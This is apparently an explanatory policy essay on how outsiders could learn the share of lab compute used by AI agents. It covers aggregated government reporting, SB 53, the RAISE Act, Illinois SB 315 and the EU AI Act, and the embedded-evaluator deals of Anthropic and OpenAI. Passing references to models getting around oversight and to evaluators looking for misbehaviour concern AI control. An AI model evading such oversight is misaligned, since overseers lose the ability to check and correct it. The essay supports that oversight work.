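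Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, which could take the form of industry-wide aggregates. Suppose three labs use 100, 100 and 200 million GPU-hours in a month, and their agents use 2, 6 and 10 million of those hours. The published aggregate would be 18 million out of 400 million, or 4.5%. If the third lab's agents doubled their use, the aggregate would rise to 7%, but the public couldn't tell whether one lab had changed or all of them had.

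An aggregate of so few companies isn't very private either. The first lab could subtract its own figures and learn that the other two averaged 5.3%. If only two labs took part, each could work out the other's share exactly. Publishing the percentage without the totals would make this harder, but a lab could approximate the totals with estimates like Epoch AI's.

Reporting to governments is an old idea in this field. In comments to the US government, Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers register details of a model before training it, including the compute infrastructure, and that the government protect the data to the highest available standards. It also called for auditors who could protect valuable intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to do that, such as having auditors work in the company's offices or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material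 to only part of the team. They propose giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

These arrangements would address most of the labs' objections. An auditor could examine the job records at the lab, and the lab could publish only the direct share, its range and the auditor's conclusion, after a delay of a few months. The lab could also round the share to a whole percentage, since decimals mean little when the range is as wide as the invented lab's 3.7% to 8%. A rival would still learn something about the lab's priorities, but not which experiments it ran or how it ran them.

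### What current laws ask for

Chan and colleagues quote a passage of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A lab could write that description without stating how much compute its agents use.

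New York's RAISE Act is another transparency law for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues compare the risks that it and SB 53 cover, and judge that both laws fully cover information security and partly cover intentional misuse and unintended behaviour. Agents' compute might be relevant background to any of these, but the comparison is about types of harm and doesn't identify a duty to report how a lab divides its chips.

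Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply, so it would presumably check the share of compute going to the company's own AI agents only if one of those rules covered it.

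The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a compute figure. Chan and colleagues say that it requires some disclosure of pre-training compute for the systems it covers. That could help an outsider estimate the line for final training runs, which was 12 million of the invented lab's 100 million GPU-hours. That line doesn't include the agents' 4 million GPU-hours or most of the experiments they launch.

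None of the four laws, as these sources describe them, requires a lab to report its agents' share of compute. But the descriptions are brief, and the full texts or the rules regulators write under them could contain further duties.

Some proposals would go beyond these laws but not necessarily produce the figure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, whose company backed the three state bills, now wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties, including for automated R&D that could accelerate other risks. Testing can show what research a model can do, but the lab's own records would still be the only source for how much compute the model gets for that research.

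### What embedded evaluators can see

Among people outside the labs, embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a company, currently have the best chance of checking the figure. Companies grant them access voluntarily, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators can see and investigate.

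On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The six have company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

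Compute records aren't on that list of exceptions, and METR had seen spending on agents' inference over time for its study of the company. METR can therefore probably see the numerator of the direct share, at least in dollars. To trace agent-launched compute, it would also need cluster schedules or job records, which neither news report mentions.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. A reader might then learn that METR had checked a figure, even if the figure was redacted.

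Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund that work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. That objection would be especially strong for a figure that might affect how investors see Anthropic, because Accenture benefits from the partnership's success.

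OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The newsletter thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. METR's, for example, looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The published terms that thezvi quotes don't mention compute allocation or spending on agents.

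Even if an OpenAI employee told an evaluator the agents' share of compute, the evaluator might be unable to publish it. Under its terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that, since they are short pilots that exclude access to the company's Slack messages and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.
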